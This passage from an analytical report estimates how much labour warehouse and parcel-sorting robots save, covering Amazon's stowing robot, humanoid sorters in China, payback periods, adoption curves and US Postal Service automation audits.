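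Some picking failures create more work for people than others. If the suction slips and the parcel stays on the belt, the arm can try again, which takes only machine time. If the arm lifts two parcels at once, the extra one may go to the wrong chute, and someone has to find it and sort it again. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* tested new planning software on arms that had eight separately controlled suction cups and could lift 35 kg, and found that it significantly cut the rate of missed picks.

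Amazon doesn't seem to publish an arm's hourly rate alongside a person's, or how many arms one attendant looks after. If each arm matched one person's speed and an attendant looked after eight, *d* would be 1 and *a* would be 0.125. Assuming induction takes a quarter of a hub's labour hours and arms handle 80% of the parcels, as they do in Wilmington, the hub would save 17.5% of its labour. With one attendant for every two arms, it would save 10%.

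Unloading a trailer is heavy work in a cramped, often hot space. Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a suction arm on a wheeled base that drives into the trailer, finds the boxes with cameras and puts them on a conveyor. According to PYMNTS's *The Hardest Job in Logistics Is Going to Robots*, the robots unload up to 700 boxes an hour for the logistics company DHL. That is a maximum reported by the vendor, with no manual rate from the same docks for comparison. It may not hold for trailers of loose bags and envelopes, since it covers only boxes.

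The labour saved at the dock depends on how many robots each attendant looks after. If a robot unloads trailers as fast as two people, it would save half the labour with its own attendant, and five-sixths if three robots shared one. Loading is harder than unloading because the robot has to build a stable wall from boxes in whatever order they arrive. PYMNTS reports that FedEx is using Mech, a two-armed robot made by Dexterity, to load trailers at production scale at its hub in Hagerstown, Maryland, but gives no hourly rate.

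### Arms that handle single items

Goods in a fulfilment centre vary far more than boxes do. Amazon's stowing robot is the best-documented machine for handling these goods, because Hudson and colleagues reported its failures as well as its speed.

The person who feeds the robots checks items for damage and rejects liquids and anything else the robots can't handle. A conveyor then fills a wall of 32 slots beside each robot. When a pod arrives, cameras estimate how much room each compartment has, and software matches an item from the wall to a compartment. A foam disc turns the item to the right angle, a hook pulls aside the elastic bands that keep goods from falling out, and two small conveyor belts in the gripper feed the item into the compartment. If the compartment is crowded, the gripper first pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank.

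In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. Human observers also labelled 100,000 of the robots' attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
| Item didn't fit, robot kept hold of it | 9.3% | Robot tries again later |
| Item fell on the floor | 3.8% | A person picks it up |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | A person may have to fix it |
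| Damage | 0.2% | A person removes the item |

Crowded compartments caused many of the failures. The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when the item went into free space, and in 67% when it had to push other items aside first.

These figures fill in most of the formula. A person needs 14.8 seconds to stow an item. The person feeding three robots spends about 5.4 seconds on each item the robots stow, so *d* is 64%. The robots produce about 5.6 faults for every 100 items stowed. Assuming each fault takes 30 seconds to fix, faults add 1.7 seconds per item and make *a* about 0.18. Amazon designed the robot to handle 80% of items. With these values, the robot removes about 42% of the labour in stowing, or 6.3% of the labour in a building where stowing takes 15% of the hours. Including repairs would lower this estimate. The calculation also treats every robot fault as extra work, although people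 drop items too.

A faster robot would reduce labour only if the feeder also worked faster. At the design speed of 300 items an hour, the feeder would have four seconds for each item, including the check for damage. Feeders who could not work that fast would each serve fewer robots, and the labour per item would stay the same.

The formula leaves out the robot's ability to speed up human stowers. People stow more slowly when they have to crouch or climb a step ladder, and Hudson and colleagues estimate that human stowers would work 4.5% faster if robots stowed only the top rows of each pod.

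Picking single items takes the largest share of hours, so automating it could save more labour than automating stowing, but Amazon has published less about it. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes models that predict whether a suction grip will hold. Amazon Robotics trained them on data from working robots and tested them on loose items, packages and a separate set of items partly hidden under others. The models did better than the older hand-engineered method, but the results measure grip quality. Estimating the labour saved would also require knowing what share of the catalogue the arm can pick and how often it stops for help.

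### Humanoids

Humanoid robots moved from demonstrations to working parcel lines in 2026, mainly in China. Most do the same job as Robin, taking small parcels from a pile, turning the label up and placing them on a sorter. They fit a workstation built for a person, so the operator doesn't have to rebuild the line.

The largest site with published figures is China Post's centre in Hangzhou, where 45 M7 robots from the Chinese company Robotera feed small parcels to the sorter (Gasgoo, *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou*, 2026). The robots handled 1,200 parcels an hour when testing began in early September and more than 1,500 by late November, according to the Chinese financial news report *物流首单大规模具身智能集群在杭州邮政投用* (东方财富网, 2026).

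Such rates depend on where the company measured them. *星动纪元自研具身分拣机器人落地十余个物流中心，分拣峰值达1500件/小时*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, relays Robotera's account that its robots sorted 1,200 parcels an hour in the laboratory but only 800 to 900 when they first reached real lines, a drop of a quarter to a third. Robotera then recorded how human sorters worked and used the data to improve its model. The 1,500 parcels an hour in the headline is described as a peak, so the average over a shift is presumably lower.

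Companies or their customers report similar figures for other deployments. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) covers China Post's centre in Guangzhou, which handles about 6.5 million items a day. A robot sorting 1,200 parcels an hour for 20 hours a day would handle 24,000, so the centre would need about 270 robots to cover its whole volume. Radio China International's *Roboter-Power für den „Double 11“-Ansturm in Chengdu* (2026) gives 1,200 parcels an hour for a trial of two humanoids at the carrier SF Express during the November shopping peak, but it isn't clear whether that is for one robot or both.

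The American company Figure has made the most direct comparison between a robot and a person. On 17 May 2026 it broadcast a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest between its Figure 03 robot and an intern. *« C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the intern won by 192 parcels, or about 19 an hour. Figure chose the task and the conditions, but a ten-hour run is a much better test than a short video, and a person's pace over ten hours is closer to what an employer gets.

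Humanoids are therefore close to people in speed at this one job, but there is less evidence on coverage and assistance. The Shenzhen report describes five half-body robots called H007 working inside a yellow fence while employees stand by and patrol. Their maker claims that each robot sorts 1,200 parcels an hour with accuracy above 95%, so each could missort up to 60 an hour. If one employee watched all five robots, *a* would be 0.2 before counting the time to correct those mistakes.

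### One building with every machine

The table applies the formula to an invented fulfilment centre that already has shelf-carrying robots and now installs machines at every main step. The stowing row uses the figures worked out above. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for machines that work well but not perfectly.

| Step | Share of hours (*s*) | Coverage (*c*) | Direct work saved (*d*) | Support added (*a*) | Building's labour removed |
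|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading and receiving | 12% | 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Stowing | 15% | 80% | 64% | 0.18 | 6.3% |
| Picking | 38% | 40% | 70% | 0.25 | 8.0% |
| Packing | 18% | 50% | 70% | 0.15 | 5.4% |
| Sorting and loading | 12% | 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 2.9% |
| Floor monitors and other | 5% | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | | about 25% |

Machines now do about half the work in this building, weighted by hours, and labour per package falls by a quarter. People still feed the machines, handle items the machines can't take and fix faults.

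Picking matters most because it accounts for the largest share of labour. If the picking arms could handle 80% of items instead of 40%, the total saving would rise from 25% to 33%. Support time matters nearly as much, since doubling it for every machine would reduce the saving from 25% to about 19%.

Coverage in the formula should be a share of hours, but companies nearly always report it as a share of items. The items machines can't handle tend to be slow for people too. If the 20% of items left to human stowers each took 50% longer than the others, the robot's 80% of items would account for only 73% of stowing hours.

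Savings from different steps can be added together, but a second machine at the same step can save only part of the labour the first one leaves. If shelf-carrying robots halve picking time and arms then halve what is left, together they save 75% of the original picking labour. For the same reason, the table has to start from the hours of a building that already has shelf-carrying robots.

### The awkward items

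The formula assumes that every minute saved reduces paid hours, which is difficult to achieve at a single station. Suppose an arm handles 1,200 parcels an hour and 5% of them need a person for 15 seconds each. That is 60 parcels and 15 minutes of work an hour. If the job used to occupy one person full-time and someone must still stand there, the operator has saved no paid hours, even though the machine handles 95% of the parcels without help.

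One person could cover several stations. Four stations would supply exactly 60 minutes of work an hour, but awkward parcels arrive at random, so a backlog would build up. By the standard queueing formula, a parcel waits 45 seconds on average if the person covers three stations and 15 seconds if the person covers two. An arm that had to stop and wait each time would lose a large part of its hour.

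Operators can avoid this by sending awkward items elsewhere. The H007 robots put parcels with blurred labels or odd shapes into a separate area, where in principle one person can handle rejects from many robots. Amazon instead screens items at the start of stowing, but the person doing it has to handle every item, including those the robot takes easily, and this handling takes up most of the remaining 5.4 seconds.

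Items are often awkward for mundane reasons. In Amazon's trial, books accounted for a notable share of the damage because their pages caught on neighbouring items and folded back. The gripper crushed very light boxes because it squeezed everything with the same force. A soft toy in a plastic bag slumped along the edge of a compartment and fell. Items under 2 mm thick sometimes stayed stuck in the gripper without the sensors detecting them. Each problem probably has a fix, and Hudson and colleagues suggest several, such as adjusting the grip to the item's weight. But a single warehouse holds more than a million different products and new ones keep arriving, so fixing the common problems still leaves many rare ones.

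Mistakes that nobody notices at the time take more labour to deal with than items the machine rejects. The next table shows how much labour a machine saves after people have corrected its errors, assuming the whole job takes 3 seconds per parcel by hand.

| Share of parcels needing correction | 15 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 2% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
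| 1% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Correcting a parcel put on the wrong truck can easily take a minute of a worker's time. If every error took that long to correct, a machine with 95% accuracy would save no labour.

Remote help doesn't necessarily save labour either. In the *PhAIL* benchmark, Arkhangelskiy (2026) timed people moving objects between bins by controlling a robotic arm. They averaged 10.5 seconds an item, compared with about 2.7 seconds for people apparently working by hand. A remote operator who has to steer the arm could therefore take about four times as long per item as someone on site moving it by hand. An operator who only has to click on the right place to grip would be much quicker.

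### Whether better AI removes the limit

Robot makers reply that this describes older machines. Conventional robots follow routines that engineers wrote for particular situations, so they fail on rare items. Newer robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The makers argue that, because these models learn from examples, they should cope with items that no engineer planned for.

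Robots have come much closer to human speed at handling warehouse items. The best entry in Amazon's first robot-picking contest managed about 30 items an hour and failed on 16% of them, against about 400 an hour for a person, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). Ten years later, Amazon's stowing robots were within 8% of people's speed. The tasks differ, and the contest teams had only a few months while the stowing robots are a large company's product, but the improvement is too large to be due entirely to these differences. Replacing fixed rules with a learned model of which stows would succeed also raised one robot's rate from 308 to 326 items an hour in a randomised test.

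Parcel robots are improving even faster. Robotera's robots went from 800–900 parcels an hour on real lines to a peak of 1,500. *大小形状全随机！机器人挑战1小时分拣1248件，最终干了1816件！* (陈, 2026) reports that a robot sorted 1,816 parcels of random sizes and shapes in a one-hour challenge in August, against a target of 1,248. The maker of the H007 expects 1,600 an hour in normal operation by mid-2027.

PhAIL, by contrast, found that AI models were much slower than people controlling the same robot arm remotely. Arkhangelskiy trained four publicly downloadable models on the same roughly 13 hours of demonstrations, then had them move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operator supervising each run didn't know which model was in use and could intervene only by pressing the safety stop. With failures counted as very long attempts, the two best models averaged about 77 seconds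 an item, roughly seven times as long as the remote operators. Each needed a safety stop in 4.2% of runs. For one of them, just moving a camera and a bin to the other side changed the share of items completed by 22 percentage points.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports similar trouble in a Siemens trial of robots packing bags into boxes, which used 2,535 recorded demonstrations. A human packer shakes the bag to settle its contents, then curls it to fit. The models had difficulty with the shaking because they have no memory of how many shakes they have done, and the operators struggled to demonstrate the curling consistently by remote control. The engineers dropped both steps from the procedure.

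These results don't really conflict. A parcel robot's job is fairly forgiving, because it can put the parcel almost anywhere on the belt as long as the label faces up. The H007's maker also spent nearly eight months developing the robot on a working postal line, at times updating the model almost daily, whereas PhAIL's models had 13 hours of examples and used their default settings. PhAIL is therefore a fair test of what a warehouse could get by downloading a model in early 2026, but not of what a well-funded company can do at one narrow task. It suggests that models still need a lot of work at the site before they can do a new task. The H007's maker says it can set up the robot at a new location in about 15 days, but that is for the same job.

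Parcels are also getting easier to handle. Liu and colleagues cite a 30% fall in the weight of UPS's domestic packages between 2012 and 2022, and an estimate by the Chinese logistics company Cainiao that more than 80% of its parcels in the 2023 Singles' Day sales weighed less than 2 kg. Robots that handle only small parcels can therefore process a large share of a hub's parcels, although the bulky ones take up a disproportionate share of working hours.

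Better models are clearly raising speed and probably raising coverage, but higher speed alone does not reduce the human time spent on corrections per parcel. A robot that goes from 1,200 to 1,600 parcels an hour at the same 5% error rate makes 80 mistakes an hour instead of 60. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would let one person look after about five times as many robots. An improvement of that kind seems likely over ten years for parcels, but less certain for loose items, which vary much more.

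Few companies publish the figures that would show how much labour their machines save. Analysts quoted in 中财网's *星动纪元45台机器人落地杭州邮区 物流商业化迈出关键一步* (2026) said the ones to watch at Hangzhou are cost per parcel, the share of parcels sent to the wrong place, and how often people intervene. If 5% of the parcels there each took a person a minute to correct, the 45 robots would save no labour. If 1% did, the robots would save about 80% of the work of feeding the sorter.

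## How quickly does automation spread once it works?

China Post's 45 robots in Hangzhou feed the sorter in one building. An operator that wants to cut labour per package across its whole network has to repeat that kind of installation in each building, which takes years even if the machines work well. Walmart, for example, began working with Symbotic, an American maker of warehouse robots, in 2015. Under their agreement, work on the last of Walmart's 42 regional distribution centres has to begin by the end of 2029.

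### From a pilot to the last building

A rollout usually starts with a pilot at one site. If that goes well, the operator redesigns its buildings around the machines, installs them at one site after another and brings each site up to full speed, a stage called ramp-up. It closes the old buildings or manual lines last. Labour per package can rise at first, because the operator needs installers and technicians while people still do the work the old way.

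Walmart signed its first contract with Symbotic in 2017, but the wide rollout didn't begin until 2021, according to Symbotic's annual report (*Form 10-K*) for the year to September 2025. In 2021 the two companies agreed to automate 25 centres and began installing, and in 2022 they extended the plan to all 42. Newer customers also start small. Medline, which distributes medical supplies, talked to Symbotic for about a year before ordering a system for one site, which Symbotic's chief executive called a proof of concept, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Symbotic Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2025).

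Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, has used Agility Robotics' Digit robot to move more than 100,000 totes at a site in Georgia, and plans to add two more sites from early 2027 (EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026)). A person moving one tote every 15 seconds would move 100,000 in about ten working weeks, so the total is good evidence that Digit can do the job but not that it saves much labour.

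Symbotic's average system takes roughly two years to go from signed order to customer acceptance. The company doesn't publish this figure, but it can be estimated from the system counts in its annual report. Over the year to September 2025, the number of working systems rose from 25 to 48, so customers accepted 23. The number in deployment, meaning ordered but not yet accepted, rose from 44 to 50, an average of about 47. Dividing 47 by 23 acceptances a year gives about two years. Some of that time passes before installation starts, and installation is getting faster. For the systems that Symbotic's largest customer accepted in the latest quarter, it took nearly three months less than that customer's historical average.

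Small systems are quicker to get running. Walmart expects a system for picking online orders inside a store to be running in about six months (Garland, 2026, *Walmart equipping a store with Symbotic fulfillment system*).

Ramp-up is harder to date. Symbotic normally operates a new system for a limited time before handing it over. At its first four centres, Walmart pays for this service until three years after it accepts the last system in each building. About half of Symbotic's 2,000 employees work at customer sites, roughly ten for every system in operation or deployment. Many of them are installers who will move on, but those who stay to maintain the machines count towards effective labour.

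These delays add up. Suppose an operator has 40 equal buildings, spends two years on a pilot and then starts work on five buildings a year. Each building takes two years to install and a third to ramp up, during which it makes half the full saving. In year 10, work has started on all 40 buildings, but only 25 are making the full saving. Five are ramping up and ten are still being fitted out. If a finished building needs 25% less labour per package, as in the invented fulfilment centre with machines at every step, the network's labour per package has fallen by about 17%. If the rollout had started four years after the pilot began, as at Walmart, the fall would be only 11%.

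### When a machine pays for itself

Operators usually decide where to install machines by calculating the payback period, the time it takes for the savings to cover the cost:

payback in years = installed cost ÷ (running hours a year × labour cost saved per running hour − yearly upkeep)

Suppose a sorting hub buys eight robot arms to place parcels on its sorter. Each arm does the work of one person, and one technician looks after all eight. The arms cost $100,000 each. Installing them, rebuilding the line and connecting everything to the hub's software costs another $1.2 million, for a total of $2 million. A floor worker costs $35 an hour including benefits and a technician costs $50, so the arms save 8 × $35 − $50 = $230 for every hour they run.

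If the machines run two shifts a day, five days a week, they operate for 4,000 hours a year. After subtracting the technician's time, they save 28,000 hours of labour a year, worth $920,000. Parts, repairs and software fees cost $120,000 a year, so the net saving is $800,000 a year and the payback period is 2.5 years.

An MIT and Mecalux survey of more than 2,000 warehouse and supply-chain professionals reported a similar figure of two to three years (Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce*). But Mecalux sells warehouse equipment, and companies whose projects went badly may be less willing to discuss them.

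The result depends heavily on utilisation, the share of the available time that the machine is working.

| How the hub uses the arms | Running hours a year | Net saving a year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly round the clock | 6,000 | $1,260,000 | 1.6 years |
| Two shifts, as planned | 4,000 | $800,000 | 2.5 years |
| Volume a quarter below plan | 3,000 | $570,000 | 3.5 years |
| One shift | 2,000 | $340,000 | 5.9 years |
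| Eight-week peak only | 960 | $101,000 | about 20 years |

The third row assumes that the hub can shorten its shifts when volume falls. If it instead runs both full shifts with fewer parcels per hour, the technician still has to be there for all 4,000 hours and payback takes 3.8 years. Arms bought only for the peak would probably wear out or become obsolete before they had paid for themselves.

If this operator approves only projects that pay back within three years, the arms would have to run about 3,400 hours a year, or 66 hours a week. A hub with one shift would fall short, however well the arms worked. Even if the arms were free, the hub would take 3.5 years to recover the remaining $1.2 million. This is a strong argument for robots that fit into existing workstations, even if each robot costs more than an arm.

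Under a three-year payback rule, firms also reject some profitable projects. If the arms last ten years, the one-shift hub spends $2 million and saves $3.4 million, before interest. Automation can therefore spread more slowly than it would if firms compared lifetime costs.

### New buildings, old buildings and smaller operators

A new building is easier to automate, because the designer can arrange everything around the machines and nobody has to keep shipping orders while installers work. If a new building halved the $1.2 million installation cost in the example, payback would fall from 2.5 years to about 1.8, excluding the cost of the building. If a retrofit instead added $300,000 in overtime and temporary storage, payback would rise to 2.9 years.

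Leases can make a new building much less attractive. Suppose that moving to an automated building saves $2 million a year in labour, and that rent is $1.5 million a year there and $1.2 million in the old building. Once the old lease ends, the move is worth $1.7 million a year. If the old lease has four years to run and the operator can't sublet, it pays both rents and the move is worth only $0.5 million a year for those four years, so the operator would probably wait.

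Symbotic argues in its annual report that rival systems of similar scale typically need a new site, while its own can be installed in phases in a working warehouse. This is a sales argument, but Walmart's decision to automate all 42 of its regional centres supports the idea that large retrofits are practical. Installing in phases takes time, but a denser storage structure that Symbotic introduced in 2025 allows Walmart's new sites to have one deployment instead of two. The chief executive expects this to cut the time needed for the same output by more than half.

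Symbotic also rescheduled deployments to use the new structure, and warned investors of slower growth in the first half of its 2026 financial year. A better machine can delay a rollout because customers would rather wait for it than install the old one.

Large operators have an advantage over small ones because their buildings run for more hours and they can spread the cost of a pilot and of new software over dozens of sites. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) reported early results from a survey of about 50,000 firms, in which companies using robots tended to be larger. Larger firms are also more likely to use artificial intelligence, which is cheaper to try than robots. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, about 37% of American businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI in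 the first months of 2026, compared with 17–20% of all businesses.

Smaller companies could get round this by paying for space in another company's automated warehouse. Symbotic and the Japanese investor SoftBank set up a joint venture, GreenBox, to offer this. GreenBox has committed to buy at least $7.5 billion of Symbotic's systems over six years. If such services catch on, small sellers could move their goods into automated buildings without buying any machines. They might then close their own warehouses, and a survey of robot ownership would not show the change.

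### How many warehouses use robots now

Published figures for current use range from about half of companies to nine in ten, depending on the question. The best recent figure comes from Supply Chain Management Review's *2026 Intralogistics Robotics Study*, which found that 52% of the companies surveyed already run robots and another 32% plan to within three years. If all of them kept to their plans, 84% would have robots by 2029. But 47% of the companies planning a first project are still educating themselves, and if none of those followed through, the figure would be about 69%.

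Both numbers are probably too high for warehouses in general, since companies interested in robots are more likely to answer a robotics survey. The figure of nine in ten comes from the Mecalux and MIT survey, which counted any use of AI or automation, a much looser test.

The Census Bureau's survey covers businesses of all kinds, but the latest results describe 2022 and don't separate out warehouses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) gives robotics adoption figures of between 23.6% and 26.9% from 2016 to 2022. These are more likely to be shares of robot users, grouped by when they adopted, because the equivalent figure for AI in 2021–2022 is 68%, far too high to be a share of all businesses. On this reading, companies took up robots at a fairly steady pace, with no acceleration by 2022.

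Counts of robots sold are easy to misread too. Ostertag (2026), in *Robot Purchases in North American Warehousing Industry Totaled $1.2B*, says that the warehouse industry bought more than 36,700 robots in 2025, but that appears to be the total for every industry. MarketScale, citing the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, reports that North American companies as a whole ordered 36,766. The car industry accounted for more than a third of the 38,000 robots installed in the United States in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026), although warehousing and logistics contributed to that year's 11% growth.

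None of these figures measures the share of packages that robots handle, which is needed to forecast labour per package. A company with one robot in one of its 20 warehouses counts as a user, just like a company that has automated every warehouse.

### The adoption curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users prove harder to convert. Plotted over time, the share of users forms an S. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

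*y*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*t* − *a*)/*b*))

Here *y* is the automated share in year *t*, and e is about 2.718. *K* is the ceiling, the share that automation eventually reaches. *a* is the midpoint, the year in which the share reaches half of *K* and grows fastest. A larger *b* means slower growth, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 × *b* years.

The early part of the adoption curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose a network automated 4% of its volume in year 1, 6% in year 2 and 9% in year 3. The table shows three curves that match the figures for years 1 and 3 exactly and the figure for year 2 to within 0.2 percentage points.

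| Ceiling (*K*) | Midpoint (*a*) | Speed (*b*) | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| 60% | 6.8 | 2.2 | 18% | 38% | 57% |
| 100% | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19% | 46% | 88% |

The curves are still close together in year 5, but by year 13, ten years after the last known figure, the highest is nearly three times the lowest. If automated buildings need 25% less labour per package, the network's labour per package would fall by 7%, 14% or 22%, depending on the curve, and the first three years of data don't show which is most likely.

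Small errors in the data also change the forecast. If one late building had reduced the share in year 3 from 9% to 8%, the curve that levels off at 100% would reach 77% in year 13 instead of 88%.

*Beyond S-curves* (2022), on predicting technologies from patent counts, warns that an S-curve fitted only to early data is too uncertain to be of much use. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), on the spread of vehicle technologies, says that estimating the speed reliably requires data from beyond the midpoint. In the invented network, the midpoint comes between years 5 and 8, so up to half of the ten years would be over before the forecaster could trust the curve.

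Curve-fitting software also tends to make forecasts too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data and explains that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. The review therefore advises forecasters to favour the highest ceiling. That corrects for the software's bias, but it doesn't show whether a warehouse that runs one shift will ever buy robots.

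The payback calculation gives a better estimate of the ceiling. A forecaster can find the buildings in a network where the machines would pay for themselves in time and add up their share of the volume. If buildings that run at least 3,400 hours a year handle 60% of the packages, 60% is a reasonable ceiling until wages or machine costs change. In that case, the middle row of the table is the best of the three.

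Such changes can start a second S-curve on top of the first. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) points out that the logistic curve assumes a single wave of growth. Warehouses, however, have already had separate waves of sorting machines, shelf-carrying robots and robot arms. Walmart agreed in October 2026 to add more automation at 25 of its regional centres, years before the first rollout is due to finish.

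For a single company with a signed contract, the rollout schedule is a better guide to the pace of automation than any adoption curve. Walmart's rollout averages fewer than five centres a year, partly limited by the capacity of the builder, Symbotic. In September 2025, Symbotic had $22.5 billion of orders still to fill and expected to turn about 12% of them into revenue over the following year. At that rate, the existing orders would take about eight years to fill, which suggests a rollout closer to a straight line than an S-curve.

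### Contracts, budgets and software

UPS's contract with the Teamsters, the union that represents its drivers and sorters, runs until 31 July 2028. According to the union's summary (Teamsters, 2023), UPS can't introduce drones or driverless vehicles during the contract without bargaining over them, and must meet the union at least 45 days before any proposed change in technology. The bargaining requirement protects drivers much more than sorters, because the only protection against a new sorting machine in the summary is the meeting.

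The World Socialist Web Site (2023) concluded that the contract gives workers virtually no protection against losing their jobs to automation. It quoted UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, saying that the company had kept its ability to automate. The outlet is hostile to the union's leadership, but its reading of the rules on sorting machines matches the union's own summary. The contract probably does little to slow automation inside UPS's buildings.

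Labour agreements may have more effect on how fast a company can turn saved hours into a smaller payroll. Under a settlement in April 2026, UPS capped its buyout offer at 7,500 drivers and agreed not to offer another severance programme until the contract expires (Bloomberg Law, *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement*, 2026). Warehouses with high staff turnover can shrink their workforce without buyouts by replacing fewer of the people who leave. The next UPS contract, whose terms are unknown, will cover more of a ten-year forecast than the present one.

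Capital budgets can delay even projects that pay for themselves quickly. Walmart's October agreement with Symbotic commits it to spending about $6 billion, with support, maintenance and spare parts costing extra (EconoTimes, *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*, 2026). Few warehouse operators could spend that much. A company that can afford to convert three buildings a year will need ten years to convert 30, even if each conversion would pay for itself in two years.

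Software also slows the spread of automation, though less visibly. The machines have to exchange data with the system that tracks stock and orders, which is often old and different at each site. Exotec, a maker of warehouse robots, warned in September 2026 that projects risk falling short when companies focus on the robots and neglect the connections to existing systems, workflows and staff (MHW Magazine's *Robots alone will not fix warehouse operations, says Exotec* (2026)). Consistent with this, the 2026 robotics study found that 74% of companies with robots had met their business goals, but that satisfaction with the cost and the time taken to see results was more mixed.

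### Wages, rental and prices

As wages rise, automation pays for itself sooner. Ostertag puts the average warehouse wage at nearly $27 an hour in June 2026, 5% higher than a year earlier and 41% higher than a decade earlier (about 3.5% a year over the decade). Employers in transport, warehousing and utilities had about 392,000 unfilled jobs, 87,000 more than the year before. This shortage of workers strengthens the case for automation further, because unfilled jobs can delay orders.

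However, rising wages alone spread automation slowly. In the example of the eight arms, if pay rose 5% a year while machine and upkeep costs stayed the same, the one-shift hub would meet the three-year rule after 11 years. At 3.5% a year, it would take nearly 16.

Renting robots could speed up adoption by removing much of the upfront cost. The warehouse operator GXO has agreed with the robot maker Apptronik to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years for a recurring fee, subject to successful trials (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). GXO's customers can switch providers, so it has good reason to avoid owning machines suited to one customer's goods.

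Rental is more likely to help with year-round work than with the Christmas peak. The eight arms would save about $221,000 over the eight weeks of the peak, so renting them would be worthwhile below about $13,800 per arm a month, provided the line could take them without being rebuilt. But most retailers are busy at the same time, and a rental company whose robots stood idle from January to October would have to recover a whole year's costs in the peak, which could easily push the price above that limit.

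It isn't clear that robots are getting cheaper. In the figures Ostertag cites for the first half of 2026, the number of robots bought rose by 2% and their total value by 7%, so the average price rose by about 5%. This may be because buyers chose more capable machines, and humanoid prices may change differently. Lower robot prices alone would also have a limited effect. In the example, halving the price of the arms would cut the payback period from 2.5 years to 2, while halving the installation cost would cut it to about 1.8.

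## Did the US Postal Service's automation save the hours it promised?

Most evidence on whether warehouse robots are worthwhile comes from companies assessing their own projects, but an independent auditor has examined five automation programmes at the US Postal Service. One met its main goals, and another cut 30% of the jobs it was supposed to cut. Nobody has published a full count of the hours saved by the other three.

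### Who checks the savings

Before a large purchase, postal managers write a decision analysis report estimating how many work hours the machines should save and how well they should perform. They reduce the estimated savings by a "capture rate" to keep the forecast conservative, so it should already allow for some shortfall. They must then report progress every quarter until 18 months after installation ends, as the Postal Service's Office of Inspector General explains in *Review of Expansion of Package Sorters Investment* (2018).

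The Postal Service's Office of Inspector General has overseen the agency for nearly 30 years, according to *The OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Postal Service's Delivering for America Plan* (2026). Its auditors can obtain the original plan and the work-hour records, and they publish management's objections next to their findings. Private carriers rarely publish their plans or the results.

The audits have weaknesses. The public versions leave out many figures, including most machine prices. Auditors also choose which programmes to examine, probably favouring those with visible problems, and pick the plants they visit by judgement instead of at random.

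### Machines for magazines and catalogues

Flats are large envelopes, catalogues, newspapers and magazines. Older machines sorted them by carrier route, and each carrier then put them into delivery order by hand. In 2006 the Postal Service approved $1.4 billion for the Flats Sequencing System, which would do that last step by machine.

The production machine failed nearly all its performance requirements in its first formal test. Postal guidelines typically call for a retest before installation, but managers went ahead without one so that savings would start sooner, according to the Inspector General's *Challenges in Controlling Costs with Standard Mail Flats and Periodicals* (2015). By August 2011 the Postal Service had installed 100 machines.

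Meanwhile, the volume of flats fell by about 46% between the arrival of the first machines and 2018. The recession caused some of the drop, and higher postage for flats led some senders to fold their catalogues down to letter size. In 2010 management cut the daily goal for each machine from 280,500 pieces to 195,500.

The Inspector General's *Flats Sequencing System Performance* (2018) covers 18 machines in and around the mid-Atlantic states. They averaged roughly 106,000 pieces a day, which was 46% below even the lower goal and 38% of the original plan. Their operators sorted 1% more pieces per work hour than the national goal. The machines were about as productive as planned when they ran, but there was too little mail for them to sort.

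Sorting a flat cost about 6 cents on the new system, against about 2 cents on the older machines. These figures leave out any time the carriers saved. If a carrier's time costs $45 an hour, the system would have to save a little over three seconds of it per piece to cover the difference. That is plausible for a task like finding the right slot for a magazine, so the cost comparison alone doesn't show that the system lost money.

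The evidence on carriers is discouraging, though. Delivery offices that received sequenced flats overran their planned office time by 14 percentage points more than offices that didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the Inspector General called for a study of the causes. The Postal Service had no current study, but management agreed to work out what the system cost and saved.

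In *Flats Sequencing System* (2010), the Inspector General judged that a projected gain of at least $872 million was optimistic. By then, managers had changed so many assumptions, including the number of sites and the schedule, that auditors found it difficult to measure success by the Postal Service's original definition.

### Driverless vehicles

Between October 2019 and April 2022, the Postal Service deployed 350 driverless tugs and pallet trucks to move containers of mail around its plants. Managers chose the plants they thought would suit the vehicles best. They expected each vehicle to run 40 hours a week, which would save $298 million in labour and remove 233 mail handler positions.

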